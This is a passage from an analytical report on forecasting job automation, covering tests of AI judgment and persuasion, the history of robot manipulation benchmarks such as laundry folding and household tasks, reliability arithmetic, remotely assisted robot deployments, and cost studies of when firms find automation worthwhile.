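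Feedback probably matters as much. A model choosing experiments sees a score after each one and can abandon a bad idea, but a model comparing proposals gets one attempt and no result. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by hiding the scoring method on four problems. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four problems, neither fall was statistically significant. The experts had also worked with the scores visible, so the comparison was unfair to the models. But much paid judgment resembles the version with hidden scoring. For example, a manager who chooses between two projects rarely learns how the rejected one would have turned out.

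The models won without original ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions had no new components either, so a lack of invention can't explain why experts do better elsewhere. The models were worse than the strongest experts at judging whether an improvement was real or due to chance. Those experts measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

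### Persuasion

In 2013, Frey and Osborne counted persuasion among the social skills that would protect jobs from automation. The chatbots of the time provided little evidence against this view. One chatbot convinced a third of the judges in a 2012 competition that it was human, but Frey and Osborne later recalled that it did so by posing as a boy from Odessa with poor language skills.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI persuaded people better than debate champions did. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations, which are stronger evidence of persuasion than a change of opinion on a questionnaire. The expectation that humans would remain better than AI at persuasion for a long time was wrong as a forecast about ability.

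Frey and Osborne had already narrowed that expectation by 2023 to long relationships built on personal contact. Their example was doctors, some of whom are much better than others at getting patients to take life-saving medicines. Raising a donation is a much briefer transaction, so the 2026 result does not contradict the narrower expectation. The result also shows only what AI can do, and charities may have reasons to keep human canvassers.

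In 2013, Frey and Osborne placed telemarketers among the jobs at highest risk of automation, although a telemarketer does little besides persuade. This seemed to be because the calls were short and followed a script. The category "persuasion" already covered at least two kinds of work with different prospects.

### Whether judgment is one part or several

The forecast defines judgment as everything that instructions and data don't settle, including taste, social skill, planning and handling rare cases. The tests show that machines have not acquired these abilities together. For example, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's opinion, but he also found that most users' feedback was negative.

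| Kind of judgment | Evidence | Machines compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next experiment, with quick scores | Jaffe and Sherburn | Ahead, by a factor of about 2.3 |
| Persuading | Hackenburg and colleagues | Ahead of debate champions and canvassers |
| Choosing which research to pursue | Baig and colleagues | Behind, 60% against an estimated 77% |
| Telling whether finished work is acceptable | Center for AI Safety | Behind, accepting two to three times too much from newer models |
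| Working out what a user wants | Mowshowitz | Poor for one leading model, on users' reports |
| Handling rare cases | None of these tests | Not measured |

This makes it impossible to tell whether sensing or judgment has advanced faster in work done on a screen. Machines passed experts at persuasion and at choosing experiments while they still had trouble inspecting a 3D model. But they also matched people at short computer chores while they were near chance at choosing research proposals. A forecaster who gave one date for judgment would be averaging milestones already reached with abilities nobody has measured.

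Someone forecasting when a job will be automated needs to know how well models started out at each kind of work, as well as the trend common to all of them. The same general models do all the work in this broad category and tend to improve at many things at once, which is an argument for keeping it. Epoch AI noted that scores on OSWorld and on a difficult mathematics test were strongly correlated with scores on tests of programming and AI research, perhaps because all of them reflect one underlying ability that a forecaster could track. But in METR's comparison, computer use and programming improved at similar rates and were still about two years apart, because one had started so far behind.

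Dividing the work more finely makes the forecast depend on how each part is measured. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best models' compute multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate it would grow sixteenfold in a year. In the same experiments, the quality of the final result doubled only every 14.6 months, which is growth of about 1.8 times a year. Both trends can hold because a model may reach the old record much sooner but then improve slowly beyond it. An employer who wants today's results faster should use the first trend, and one who wants better results should use the second.

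A company can also drop the measure a forecast depends on. Epoch AI asked forecasters in its survey whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the persuasion risk from its models from medium to high during 2025. The median forecast was 40%. OpenAI dropped the category in April, so the question was never answered. The OSWorld question could still be answered because anyone could run the test at the end of the year.

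A forecaster should probably replace "judgment" with the particular decisions a job requires, and give dates only for decisions that have a repeatable test and a human score for comparison. For a fundraiser, this would mean persuasion, which machines can already do, and keeping donors' trust over years, which needs a separate test. For a research manager, it would mean choosing problems and recognising when a result is due to luck.

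Parts of many jobs will remain even when models can do the work these tests measure. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and most tests give the model everything it needs in advance. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an eight-hour horizon means roughly what a new hire or an outside contractor could do in eight hours, which is less than an experienced employee who knows the organisation could do. The hotel cleaner who finds a phone charger and half a sandwich has to guess what an absent guest would want and notice when a room is unusual. She needs no research taste and little persuasion, and there is the least evidence about the kinds of judgment she does need.

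## The robotics record

Evidence about manipulation has to come from robots, because office software doesn't handle physical objects. Much of it is hard to compare over time, because laboratories and companies choose their own tasks and define success themselves. But a few tasks have changed little, so a forecaster can track how often robots succeeded at them, how fast they worked, how much people helped and which ability failed.

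### Folding laundry since 2010

In 2010, a two-armed robot at the University of California, Berkeley, picked up a crumpled towel from a table, found its corners, folded it and added it to a stack. *Cloth grasp point detection based on multiple-view geometric cues* (2010) reports success in all 50 trials with single towels, and also with a pile of five. Despite that success rate, folding a single towel was still one of robots' trickiest tasks sixteen years later, according to DeGeurin (2026) in *Robots are finally folding towels*.

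The Berkeley robot was reliable but extremely slow, mainly because of its vision. Pieter Abbeel, whose laboratory built the system, explained why in the University of California's *The physics of folding clothes* (2011). Comparing two camera images took two or three seconds, but the robot needed so many views that finding one corner could take five minutes, and it then had to search for a second.

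*SpeedFolding* (2022) describes a later two-armed robot that folded garments in under two minutes on average, with a 93% success rate. It managed 30 to 40 folds an hour, compared with three to six for earlier systems. The robot could fling a crumpled garment open, which made the camera images much easier to interpret. A better movement had partly solved a sensing problem, so sensing and manipulation are less independent than forecasting them separately implies.

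The next large step came from Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that makes AI models for robots. *π∗0.6* (2025) reports tests in which a robot with two simple grippers had 200 seconds to take a T-shirt or a pair of shorts from a basket, flatten it, fold it and stack it. It succeeded more than 90% of the time. It succeeded less often with button-up shirts, for which it had 500 seconds. After learning from its own attempts and from people's corrections, it folded more than twice as many of these shirts per hour and failed about half as often. People still had to judge each attempt and set up the next one.

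*π0.7* (2026) describes a newer general model that matched the specially trained versions at laundry, espresso and box building, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. The model also folded T-shirts with 80% success on an industrial robot for which the company had collected no folding data. Experienced human operators did about as well when they first controlled that robot remotely, so some of the failures may be due to its arms and grippers rather than the model.

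| Year | Robot | Laundry | Success | Speed | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Berkeley | Towels | 50 of 50 | About 3 to 6 an hour | None during folding |
| 2022 | SpeedFolding | Garments in any starting position | 93% | 30 to 40 an hour | Labels for some training data |
| 2025 | π∗0.6 | T-shirts and shorts from a basket | Above 90% | Under 200 seconds each | Judging attempts and resetting the scene |

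The success rates in the table have hardly changed in fifteen years and, if anything, have fallen slightly, but the robots became much faster and handled more kinds of clothing. A forecaster who tracked only success rates would have missed the progress that matters most to a laundry.

General-purpose AI models, which learn mostly from text and images, do much worse with cloth than with other objects. *RoboUniverse-10K* (2026) tested them on 500 simulated robot tasks. The four best models succeeded on 77% of tasks that involved passing an object between two hands and 68% of pick-and-place tasks, but only 36% of cloth tasks. None could fold a towel in half. GPT-6.2 Astra folded it diagonally and Claude Opus 5.5 crumpled it. Stronger models were 35 to 38 percentage points better than middling ones at picking and placing, assembly and tool use, but only 3 points better with cloth.

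Physical Intelligence's results with shirts suggest that models can't handle cloth without much training on it. This conclusion is narrower than that of *RoboUniverse-10K*, which describes cloth as a limit for all current models. Improvements in general capability have not made up for a lack of training on cloth.

### Disaster robots and warehouse shelves

In June 2015, the US defence research agency DARPA held the finals of its Robotics Challenge in California. Twenty-three teams had an hour for eight disaster-response tasks, including driving a vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. Three teams completed all eight, and the winning robot, from the South Korean institute KAIST, took about 44 minutes. Human operators supplied much of the judgment, guiding the robots remotely over a connection that DARPA deliberately disrupted.

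The most visible failures were falls. Few robots could get up again, so one bad step could use up most of a team's hour. KAIST's robot avoided much of this risk by kneeling and rolling on wheels. Its engineers had designed around the difficult skill of balancing on two legs instead of waiting for robots to acquire it.

The Amazon picking contests, held from 2015 to 2017, required robots to find listed products in crowded shelf bins and take them out without remote control. Nikolaus Correll and colleagues reported that the best robot in the first contest picked about 30 items an hour with a 16% failure rate, while a person could do a harder version of the task at about 400 an hour with hardly any errors. In 2016, the winning robot from Delft University of Technology reached about 100 an hour but still failed on roughly one item in six.

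Many teams picked up objects with suction cups instead of gripping them with fingers, though suction works badly on mesh and loose packaging. The robots still had to recognise products that were partly hidden behind others. In 2017 Amazon made recognition harder by revealing some of the products only shortly before each run.

### Household tasks from start to finish

Most jobs consist of many such actions in a row. Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge* tests such sequences with 100 complete household tasks in simulation, ranging from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. Teams control a two-armed robot on a wheeled base and train it on recordings of people operating the same robot remotely. The organisers count fully completed tasks and also give each run a Q-score, which Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard* defines as the share of a task's goals that the robot achieves.

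*Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) describes the system that won in 2025. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the one that came second in 2026.

| | 2025 winner | 2026 second place |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 100 |
| Time limit, relative to a human operator | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Tasks fully completed on held-out tests | 12.4% | 41.2% |
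| Q-score on held-out tests | 0.260 | 0.615 |

*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, reports 45.4% full completion on the public version of the 2026 tests. Half the tasks were new and the average task was slightly shorter, so the figures for the two years are not strictly comparable. But the time limit was also tighter, and a rise from 12% to over 40% is too large for the shorter tasks to explain.

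The 2025 winners entered again and came ninth. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026), they labelled the causes of failure on ten tasks from both years. When a run failed for several reasons, they gave each reason an equal share of the failure.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that fully succeeded | 20% | 36% |
| Failures from wrong order of steps | 13.0 | 6.7 |
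| Failures from falling over | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Failures of dexterity, mostly inaccurate grasping or placing | 29.8 | 32.2 |

Manipulation probably improved along with planning, although the raw counts show improvement only in planning. A robot that no longer falls over or skips a step has more opportunities to drop something. If each task was run ten times, as in the rest of the evaluation, about 50 of the 100 runs in 2025 either succeeded or failed through clumsiness, and clumsiness spoiled 60% of those. In 2026, it spoiled 47% of about 68 such runs.

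The planning failures also had a simple cause. Many recordings continued after the human operator had finished the task, and Larchenko and colleagues concluded that this often taught the 2025 robot to stop too early, so they cut the recordings at the moment of success. The apparent poor judgment was partly a fault in the training data, and a forecaster who treated it as a deep limitation would have predicted too late a date for overcoming it.

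For 14 tasks on which the trained model did badly, the team let GPT-6 Astra control the robot by writing short programs. After practising on similar versions of each task, Astra had an average Q-score of 0.64, compared with 0.11 for the trained model. The gap is partly due to the team choosing tasks on which Astra had done better in trials or the trained model had scored about zero. A typical run took 38 minutes, about 17 times longer than real time, and cost tens of dollars.

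Astra also had two advantages in the simulator that it would not have in a real kitchen. The simulator paused while the model was computing, and its depth cameras located objects to within about a thousandth of a millimetre. Astra still struggled with pouring and sometimes with precise placement.

### Why a good demonstration is not enough

If a robot completes each step with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes *n* steps in a row with probability

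P(no failures) = *p*^*n*

If failures are independent, a robot that succeeds at 99% of steps finishes a 50-step job without help about 61% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.61). Suppose, for illustration, that cleaning a hotel room takes 50 steps and a shift covers 12 rooms. The robot would then finish a whole shift without help about 0.2% of the time (0.99^600 ≈ 0.002).

| Success at each step | 10 steps | One room (50 steps) | One shift (600 steps) |
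|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | Almost never |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 55% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 94% |

A demonstration requires one successful run. If a robot completes each step 99% of the time, a company would need fewer than two attempts on average to film it cleaning a whole room. The same robot would fail about six times in a shift, and somebody would have to deal with each failure. Raising the success rate to 99.9% would prevent nine-tenths of these failures, although the video would look almost the same.

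Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, measured a similar drop. Their model succeeded 80% of the time at single actions in a simulated kitchen. When a planner combined these actions into tasks of 2 to 15 parts, the robot completed only 19% of them. If each action succeeded independently 80% of the time, a task of seven or eight parts would have about the same success rate, because 0.8^7.4 ≈ 0.19.

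From recordings of the 81 failed runs, Wang and colleagues traced 53% of the failures to manipulation, 21% to planning and 26% to moving around. In many of the movement failures, the robot reached the right part of the kitchen but stopped where its arm couldn't do the next action properly. Testing each action separately would not have revealed this problem. The team left the action model unchanged and added a memory, worked examples, and corrections to the robot's position. The success rate rose to 47%, equivalent to raising each part's reliability from 80% to 90%. On two tasks with a real robot, successes rose from 5 to 13 out of 20 runs.

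Robots can also improve their chances by recovering from failures. If a robot corrects a share *r* of its failed steps, its effective success rate per step is

*p* + *r*(1 − *p*)

The Shanghai team tested recovery on a real robot that prepared filter coffee. At two steps that involved handling the filter, retrying recovered from 14% and 8% of failures. The team then added a component that used the record of recent movements to change the next attempt, which raised the recovery rates to 94% and 82%. In a hypothetical 50-step job with 90% success at each step before recovery, recovering from 94% of failures instead of 14% would raise the robot's chance of finishing from about 1% to about 74%.

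The 2025 BEHAVIOR winners trained their robot on recordings that contained almost no mistakes, so it had no examples of how to continue after closing its gripper on empty air. A simple rule that reopened the gripper roughly doubled the success rate on selected tasks where this error was common.

The formula is only a guide, because real steps are not independent. A badly placed cup makes the next step harder, and poor lighting may spoil many steps in one room and none in another. But the formula still gives forecasters good reason to ask how often a robot fails per shift and how often it recovers. A forecast of when manipulation will be automated will probably be too early if it is based on how often a robot grasps an object.

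### Paid work and remote help

Companies can sell a robot's work before the robot is fully reliable if people step in when it fails. Two robot makers described such arrangements in *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (Physical Intelligence, February 2026). Weave's robots fold customers' clothes at a laundromat in San Francisco, and Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses. Both companies employ staff who intervene remotely.

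One Ultra robot worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that percentage is a share of time, as in Weave's figures, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports 92% autonomy for the laundry robot and a speed of 165 items an hour for the packing robot. Packing is a different task from picking products off shelves, so that speed isn't directly comparable with speeds in the Amazon contests.

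These percentages describe partial automation. At 96.4%, one remote worker could in theory look after 28 robots, if no two ever needed help at once. At 92%, the limit would be about 12. The percentages also don't measure how often the robots need help, since 17 minutes could be one long intervention or a hundred short ones. Weave reported that adding its own data to the model's early training halved the number of interventions per load and cut repeated missed grasps by 42%.

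By the end of 2026, robots had a secure place in some workplaces and were still on trial in others, depending largely on how much the objects varied:

- **Warehouses.** Ultra described its robots as a revenue-earning fleet across the United States that was growing towards hundreds. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, and a companion post, wrote that his company Robust AI has mobile robots working across North America with no remote operators. Workers can grab these robots by a handlebar and redirect them.
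- **Car plants.** The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 new industrial robots worldwide in 2024, across all kinds of factory. Such robots are very good at fitting identical parts together, as Abbeel pointed out in 2011, but that work involves little novelty. Human-shaped robots are much newer there. The robot maker Figure reported in 2025 that its machines had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina.
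- **Homes.** One of the companies Brooks founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, but a robot vacuum cleaner avoids manipulation almost entirely. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reported Figure's September test of harder chores in 30 unfamiliar homes. Its robots fully completed 56% of trials that involved tidying living rooms, folding towels or making beds.

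Figure ran its home test itself but required the robot to finish the whole task, a stricter standard than many demonstrations meet. A robot that fails to finish 44% of such trials could not yet work unattended in a hotel. Brooks is also sceptical of filmed demonstrations by human-shaped robots, because the "homes" are film sets with wide, clear walkways and nobody else around.

AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI* reported in December 2026 that the security company Asylon would test Digit, Agility's human-shaped robot, in aircraft inspections at a US Air Force base over 18 months. The test, which is still short of routine use, was Agility's first new test deployment since the company began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange.

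Investment is a poor guide to how many robots are at work. State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* reviews a forecast that investment in humanoid robots would fall because companies were struggling to find uses that customers would pay for. Investment instead rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. The forecasters had assumed that investors would wait for evidence from customers. They now recommend watching whether customers renew their contracts, how many hours the robots work and how often people intervene.

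A robotics company's funding can far exceed its sales, as in the case of Physical Intelligence. The company opened its newest models to other robot companies in October 2026 (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). Two weeks later, Dina (2026) reported in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* that investors were discussing a valuation of about $20 billion.

### Whether hands need touch

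Brooks doubts that more video will make robot hands dexterous, and does not expect such hands to be generally available before 2030. He gave his reasons in a 2025 essay on humanoid robots. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and people with numbed fingertips take several times as long to pick up and light a match, even though they can see it. A video of someone folding a towel shows where the fingers went but not how hard they pressed or when the cloth began to slip. Brooks also argued that speech and image recognition succeeded partly because engineers already knew how to record and prepare sound and pictures, and that no such tradition exists for touch.

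The robotics chapter of Stanford's *Emerging Technology Review* (2026) agrees that robots need measurements of touch and precise motion, which are slow and expensive to collect. Language models train on around 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, while the largest robot datasets contain about a million episodes, each a recording of one attempt at a task. An episode holds far more information than a token, so the counts aren't directly comparable, but robot data is still scarce. The chapter also says that simulations often fail to reproduce the physical world's unpredictability. It treats data mainly as a bottleneck that better collection could relieve, whereas Brooks thinks developers are collecting the wrong kind.

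The BEHAVIOR results are consistent with Brooks's view. GPT-6 Astra's tools for controlling the robot gave it no contact or force readings, so it had to judge from pictures and finger positions whether it was holding anything. Poor dexterity was also the most common cause of failure for the trained robots in both years. But Larchenko and colleagues attribute most of Astra's failures to too little practice, and the challenge included no robot with touch sensors for comparison.

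The best evidence against Brooks is the work that robots already do without touch sensors. Physical Intelligence's 2025 robot used only three cameras and the positions of its joints and grippers. It ground and pressed coffee, locked the holder into an espresso machine, and served a double espresso within 200 seconds more than 90% of the time. It was about as successful at folding cardboard boxes, where most failures came from running out of time.

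Larger and better datasets have also produced big gains. Figure's home robots completed 56% of trials after training on the company's dataset of human behaviour, compared with 9% without it. Larchenko and colleagues found that their robot tried to recover from mistakes more often after training on 100 tasks instead of 50, although nobody had shown it how to recover.

A more optimistic view is that general-purpose models will take over the control of robots. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* that OpenAI had moved its robotics researchers to other teams as its general models began running robots. The Shanghai team notes that GPT-6 Astra ranked above all 40 publicly available robot models in one comparison across 42 tasks, although it was still weak at precise and fast movements. The failures with towels in *RoboUniverse-10K* suggest that general ability alone may not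 be enough.

The two sides are partly talking about different things, because Brooks is asking when robots will have hands like ours, while Physical Intelligence chooses tasks that two-fingered grippers can do. How far a gripper closes also provides a crude substitute for touch, since a gripper that closes further than expected is probably holding nothing. An employer doesn't need a robot with humanlike hands if grippers and a few changes to the work are enough. Researchers could measure how much touch matters by training two otherwise identical robots on the same tasks, one with touch sensors and one without, and comparing their failures per shift.

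Whether a hotel cleaning robot needs touch sensors probably depends on the task. Robots without them can already fold towels, and Figure has tested such robots at making beds. None of these tests on real robots measured how well a robot scrubs a bathroom, where the pressure on the surface matters and the cloth hides much of what the camera needs to see.

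## Cost and adoption studies

A hotel has no reason to buy a bathroom-cleaning robot if a person will do the work for less. Most exposure studies leave out the price of the machine. A few researchers have estimated that price, and others have measured what happens after people start using a tool that works.

### What a machine that can see would cost

In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Svanberg, Li and colleagues estimated which tasks American businesses would save money by automating with computer vision. They chose vision because its costs were better understood than those of other kinds of AI. Among nearly 20,000 task descriptions in O*NET, they found 420 tasks that computer vision could take over, such as inspecting products for damage. Of these, 414 exist in US businesses outside farming.

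1. **The accuracy the task needs.** They surveyed people familiar with the work, and got about nine answers per task. One of their thresholds was the level of error at which an employer would dismiss a worker.
2. **The cost of a system that reaches it.** Engineers cost the same for every task, $1,765,000 at the start and about $243,000 a year for maintenance. Data and training cost more when the task demands higher accuracy, and the increase is steep.
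3. **The pay saved.** This is the workers' pay and benefits multiplied by the share of their job that the task takes up.
4. **The decision.** A firm builds the system if it costs less than the workers' time over five years, with later years discounted at 5%.

Their example is a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000, for whom checking ingredients is about 6% of the job. Automating the checks would save

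5 × $48,000 × 0.06 = $14,400 a year

which Svanberg and colleagues round to $14,000 and call far too little to pay for a vision system. Their own assumptions show how far. With benefits included, the saving is about $20,900 a year, and five years of it are worth about $95,000 today. The engineers alone would cost $2.87 million over the same period, thirty times as much. Even a minimal system, with a small team and free data and computing, would cost about $723,000.

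The engineers cost the same however many bakers a firm employs, and running the system would add less than $50 a year per baker. A firm with about 150 bakers could therefore cover the engineering, but it would need more bakers to cover data and training as well. Svanberg and colleagues call the size at which a system breaks even its minimum viable scale.

Across the economy, exposed vision tasks accounted for 1.6% of pay. Firms would have saved money by automating tasks that made up 23% of that pay, or 0.4% of all pay. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, written by some of the same researchers, estimates that 80% of vision tasks were technically feasible to automate. Someone who forecast adoption from feasibility alone would have expected more than three times as much automation as the costs justified.

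The 23% estimate depends on rough inputs. The engineering costs came from a single demand-forecasting project that did not involve vision. About 40% of the tasks needed accuracy above 95%, which was outside the range of the cost data, so the researchers had to extrapolate. But their checks still found that most exposed work wasn't worth automating. Changing one cost at a time never raised the share worth automating above 33%, and assuming the minimal system for every task raised it only to 49%.

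Svanberg and colleagues also compared their scores with unemployment risk. The scores explained 10.9% of the variation in risk between broad groups of occupations from 2010 to 2020, compared with 0.1% for Frey and Osborne's probabilities and 10.7% for Arntz and colleagues' estimates. This is weak support for adding cost to a forecast. The researchers used prices from after 2020 to explain the earlier variation, and they entered exposure and cost together, so their results can't show how much cost contributed.

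### From a price to a date

A forecaster can turn a cost estimate into a date by asking how quickly the price will fall. If a system costs *k* times what it saves, and its cost falls by a share *d* each year while wages stay the same, it breaks even after

ln(*k*) / −ln(1 − *d*) years

For the bakery, *k* is about 30. If the machine's abilities stay the same, the wait is 32 years if costs fall by 10% a year, 15 years at 20%, and 5 years at 50%.

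Svanberg and colleagues ran a similar projection for all vision tasks, starting from 2022. If costs halved every year, machines would have the advantage in half the tasks by 2026. If costs fell by 10% a year, machines would still have the advantage in fewer than half the tasks in 2042. The researchers cited an estimate that computing costs were falling by 22% a year, but the costs of salaries and data may not fall too. If computing made up half the cost of a system and the other costs stayed the same, ten years of 22% falls would cut the cost of computing by 92% but the cost of the whole system by only 46%.

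Sharing a system has a larger effect than waiting. Thirty bakeries like the one in the example could split the engineering bill and roughly break even immediately. If one system did each task for the whole US economy, automation would be cost-effective for tasks that account for 88% of exposed wages, instead of 23%. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that this would happen soon, because a system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find cancer in ultrasound images, firms keep their pictures private, and a seller has to win over customers one by one.

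They also thought it unlikely that general AI models would replace specialised systems entirely, partly because they expected progress in general models to slow. That part of the argument now looks weak. A bakery can now show a photograph of its flour to a general model without training anything, which is much closer to sharing a system than to building one. It would still have to pay for cameras and for testing whether the model catches spoiled ingredients often enough. But a forecaster who used the 2024 engineering costs for every vision task today would probably predict automation too late.

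### Why a firm may stop at partial automation

Svanberg and colleagues gave firms only two options, a system as accurate as a worker or no system. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, let the firm choose how accurate the system should be. Several people worked on both studies. If *W* is what the firm now pays for a task, δ the share of the task that depends on sight, and *a* the accuracy it chooses, the total cost is

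*C*(*a*) = [1 − δ*r*(*a*)]*W* + κ(*a*)

where κ(*a*) is the cost of the system and *r*(*a*) is the share of the visual work it saves. The firm raises accuracy until a further improvement would cost more than the labour it saves.

Li and colleagues found *r* by measuring how much uncertainty the system removes. For example, an inspector sorting parts into eight equally common types needs three yes-or-no questions, because each answer halves the possibilities. If the system narrows the choice to two types, only one question remains, so the system has saved two-thirds of the work. The method is based on psychological experiments in which people took longer to choose when there was more uncertainty. It may overstate the savings, since an inspector who doesn't trust the system will inspect the part again from the beginning.

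Li and colleagues trained vision models in 80 configurations to see how accuracy changes with spending. On a task with two possible answers, a small system saved about 80% of the work. A larger one, with four times the data and about a hundred times the training computation, saved 91%. When costs rise this way, the last part of a task can be the most expensive to automate.

Suppose, with invented prices, that a firm spends $100,000 on such a task, and that the small system costs $30,000 and the large one $60,000. The small system is the best choice:

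| | One firm | Ten firms sharing one system |
|---|---|---|
| No system | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Small system, saving 80% | $50,000 | $230,000 |
| Large system, saving 91% | $69,000 | $150,000 |

Firms then choose partial automation deliberately, and would do so even if a better machine were already on the market. But when ten firms share the cost, the extra accuracy is worth buying.

The study applied this reasoning to 420 tasks in 263 occupations. It used a survey of 3,778 people who knew the work and GPT-4o's estimates of each task's complexity, which researchers checked. If every firm built its own systems, automation would be cost-effective for work representing 10.8% of exposed wages, with 8.4% from partial automation and 2.4% from full automation. The total would rise to 96.7% if firms in the same narrow industry shared systems, and to 99.6% if the whole economy shared one system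 per task.

Forecasters could use the number of possible answers in a visual task to help estimate how much of an occupation's work can be automated. Industry-wide systems could automate 24% of airport security screeners' working time, nearly all the time they spend on visual tasks, because each task has only a few possible answers. Zoologists spend about 13% of their time on visual tasks, but the systems could automate only about 6% of their working time, because identifying an animal can mean choosing among some 250 species.

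Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the long-run outcome rather than a stage on the way to full automation. Their figures support this only when each firm builds its own system. When one system serves the whole economy, full automation covers 95.8% of exposed wages and partial automation less than 4%. Whether partial automation lasts therefore depends on how AI companies sell their products, and they already sell the same general models to many customers.

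### Why 23% and 11% are not a trend

The two studies used different methods, so their results don't show that the share worth automating fell by half between 2024 and 2026.

| | Svanberg and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's options | Match a worker's accuracy or do nothing | Any level of accuracy |
| Pay counted as exposed | The whole task | Only the part that depends on sight |
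| Cost of accuracy | Formula from earlier research | New training experiments |
| Wage data | 2022 | 2024 |
| Worth automating, one firm at a time | 23% | 10.8% |
| Worth automating, one system for the economy | 88% | 99.6% |

Counting only the visual part of a task reduces a small firm's potential savings but not its engineering costs. Letting the firm choose lower accuracy makes some additional tasks worth automating, but it also reduces the amount automated in tasks where the firm would otherwise have bought the full system. A rise or fall in the cost of AI alone couldn't explain why the last two rows of the table move in opposite directions. To measure a trend, researchers would have to rerun one of the models with only the prices updated.

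### McKinsey's date for half of all work

Both cost studies cover one ability, sensing. The consultancy McKinsey tried to forecast the whole sequence from abilities to adoption for every kind of work. *A future that works* (Kane, 2017), a presentation of McKinsey's model, describes how the firm divided about 800 occupations into 2,000 work activities and listed the capabilities they require. The 18 capabilities cover perception, language, reasoning, physical skills (fine motor skills, gross motor skills, navigation and mobility) and social skills (sensing emotions, reasoning about them and responding to them).

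McKinsey estimated when technology would reach the level each activity needs in every capability. It then added time to develop a product and assumed that adoption would start once the product cost less than the workers and spread over the following years. This forecast has many more parts than the hotel example, but automating an activity again becomes feasible only when the last capability arrives.

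In 2017, McKinsey estimated that half of the world's work activities could be automated by about 2055, give or take 20 years. Its 2023 report on generative AI moved the midpoint to 2045, with a range of 2030 to 2060. The expected wait fell from 38 years in the first estimate to 22 in the second.

The revision doesn't prove the first forecast wrong, since 2045 lies well inside the original range. But a forty-year range is very hard to contradict, and a government planning its training budget could have done little with it. Svanberg and colleagues made a similar complaint about another McKinsey report from 2023, which estimated AI adoption at 4% to 55%.

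Splitting work into capabilities made McKinsey's revision easier to understand. McKinsey attributed the move to earlier dates largely to progress in language, so a reader could ask whether that progress also mattered for activities that need dexterity. But the dates for the 18 capabilities were mostly judgments by McKinsey and the experts it consulted, which outsiders can't easily check. McKinsey also sells companies advice about automation, so it benefits when clients believe large changes are coming.

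### When the bottleneck moves downstream

Workers can adopt a tool quickly and still not produce much more. This is easy to see in programming, because developers leave records of each stage of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared people who began using AI tools with similar developers a year earlier, and measured the difference 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

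The table shows the increase associated with each generation of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents work alone on an assigned task. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request is a request for colleagues to review changes and add them to the project.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
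|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | None directly | 30% |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by about 180%, but releases of finished software rose by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work that people still do between writing code and publishing it, such as reviewing changes.

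A rough calculation shows how strongly this limits the gains. If AI speeds up a share *s* of the work by a factor *k* and leaves the rest alone, total output rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

Commits rose by a factor of 2.8 and releases by a factor of 1.3. These figures fit the formula if the work that sped up made up about 36% of the effort behind a release. In that case, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%. Demirer and colleagues fitted a more flexible model and also found that AI output and human effort are poor substitutes for each other.

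The bottleneck can also move. Autocomplete helps only with writing code, so its effect fades at each later stage. Autonomous agents raised pull requests by more than twice as much as commits because they can prepare a whole pull request. Review then becomes the bottleneck. If agents take over review as well, the bottleneck will move again, possibly to finding customers. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of the new apps was no higher than that of earlier batches.

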